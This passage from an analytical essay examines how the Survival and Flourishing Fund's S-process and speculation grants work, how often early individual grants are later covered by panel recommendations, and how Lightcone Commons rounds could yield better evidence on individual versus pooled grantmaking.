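If they take turns, X and Z get $60,000 each and Y gets nothing, whereas following their average opinion would give each project $40,000. Since 2024 the fund has included a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, but that recommender directed only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million in 2025.

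The S-process resembles regranting in that one enthusiast can get a project funded. Unlike regrantors, the recommenders see a common pool of applications, and the algorithm stops them from each leaving a popular project for the others to fund. If a study counted a fund that uses the S-process as "central" and found that it did well, part of that success would be due to individual choice.

### What happens to a speculation grant

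Individuals have even more freedom with speculation grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, written when the budgets totaled about $4 million, cautions that individuals choose these grants, not a committee that reflects the fund's values. Each person typically has $400,000 to give.

*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, explains the rules with an example. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. If the institute's total recommendation in the next round is $120,000, Tallinn pays the other $70,000. If it is only $30,000, the institute keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

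A separate calculation adjusts Alice's budget. Suppose the recommenders' curves imply that her $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best grants in the round. Tallinn chooses how much to multiply that $33,000 when rewarding her. If he triples it, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for future grants. If he doesn't multiply it, she has $183,000. Her budget can therefore grow even when the recommenders judged her grant a third less valuable per dollar than the best ones. If Alice is also a recommender, the fund leaves out her own curves when it calculates her reward.

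The fund doesn't seem to publish a repayment rate, but one can calculate how much of the early money later recommendations covered. The 2023 figure includes recommendations by Lightspeed, which ran at the same time.

| Round | Speculation grants | Covered by later recommendations | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $3.70M | $1.97M | 53% |
| 2024 | $4.84M | $3.99M | 82% |
| 2025 | $7.67M | $7.08M | 92% |

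This doesn't prove that individuals' early choices are usually right or improving. The 2024 and 2025 lists include only organizations that the round recommended for funding, so they leave out early grants to projects that the panel rejected completely. About 120 applications reached the recommenders in 2025, and 88 received recommendations. If 30 of the others had also received speculation grants of average size, the share covered would fall from 92 to about 68 percent.

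Many of the early grants were also small compared with what followed. Of the 71 speculation grants listed in 2024, 42 were for $20,000 or less. Longview Philanthropy got $10,000 early and was later recommended for $522,000. These small grants served largely to get applicants into the round, because only applicants with a speculation grant are guaranteed a place. That rule still applied in 2026, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, though recommenders can let others in. The round also grew from $19 million in 2024 to $34 million in 2025, and larger recommendations cover early grants more easily.

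With so few large grants, one decision can change the share covered a lot. In 2024 a lab at the Australian National University received $480,000 early but a recommendation of only $32,000 in the round. Without that grant, the share covered would have been 91 percent instead of 82. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $577,000 early, of which Tallinn's recommendation covered $60,000. But the round's other donor, the Future of Life Institute, was due to give the same organization $769,000. Counting the early grant as fully covered would raise the 2023 share from 53 to 67 percent.

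### Agreement with a panel

The more basic problem is that repayment measures whether a panel agrees with an individual, usually before anyone knows how the project turned out. In 2024, individuals gave the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000, and the round's panel recommended $53,000. The next year, the figures were $235,000 and $85,000. The panel may have been right both times. But if the institute's research turns out to matter, the individuals made excellent grants that would mostly count as failures in the repayment figures.

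A grant to a project that the panel has wrongly overlooked will therefore look bad until the panel changes its mind. The fund acknowledges that speculators can back projects the panel is unlikely to value, but doing so shrinks their budgets.

The panel isn't fully independent either. Five of the nine recommenders the fund named in 2025 were also on its public list of speculators. Leaving out Alice's curves when calculating her reward doesn't remove any influence she had on her colleagues' curves through what she said in meetings.

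The early grant can also change what the panel sees. It gets the project into the round, and recommenders can see that someone they may respect was willing to risk part of a budget on it. The money may pay for a prototype or a new hire, so the project looks stronger by the time they read about it. That improvement is a benefit of funding early, but it means the panel's approval is partly a result of the grant.

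A funder could reduce these problems by hiding the early grants from some recommenders until they had drawn their first curves. It could also admit a random sample of applicants who had no speculation grant. If the panel liked them as much as the applicants who had one, the speculators' choices would add little.

### Lightcone Commons as a source of data

Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), announced rounds every three months in which applicants no longer need an early grant to compete on equal terms. Donors can still give budgets to "direct grantors", who approve grants immediately and on their own. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to it goes back into that person's budget. Habryka encourages donors to give more to grantors whose choices the evaluators rate highly, and to partly repay those whose projects narrowly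 missed out. Lightspeed had used the same idea in 2023 for urgent "venture grants", as *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* explains.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on them. The round can provide little evidence about repayment, because Habryka had planned only a limited number of direct grants.

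Later rounds could be more useful. The platform imports applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so evaluators with different methods can consider the same applicants. Each evaluator submits a complete list of the order in which they would spend money if they were the only donor. A researcher could use these lists to find which grants each evaluator would have made alone and which the average of their lists would have produced, then check a few years later how those projects had done.

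Evaluators can see one another's lists by default, though, and may copy them. Saving a private first draft from each evaluator would solve that. The researcher would also need to follow the unfunded projects and know which had found money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons charges donors a platform fee of 3 percent, or $600,000 on a $20 million round. About a third of that fee would pay for the blind review of 350 grants described above.
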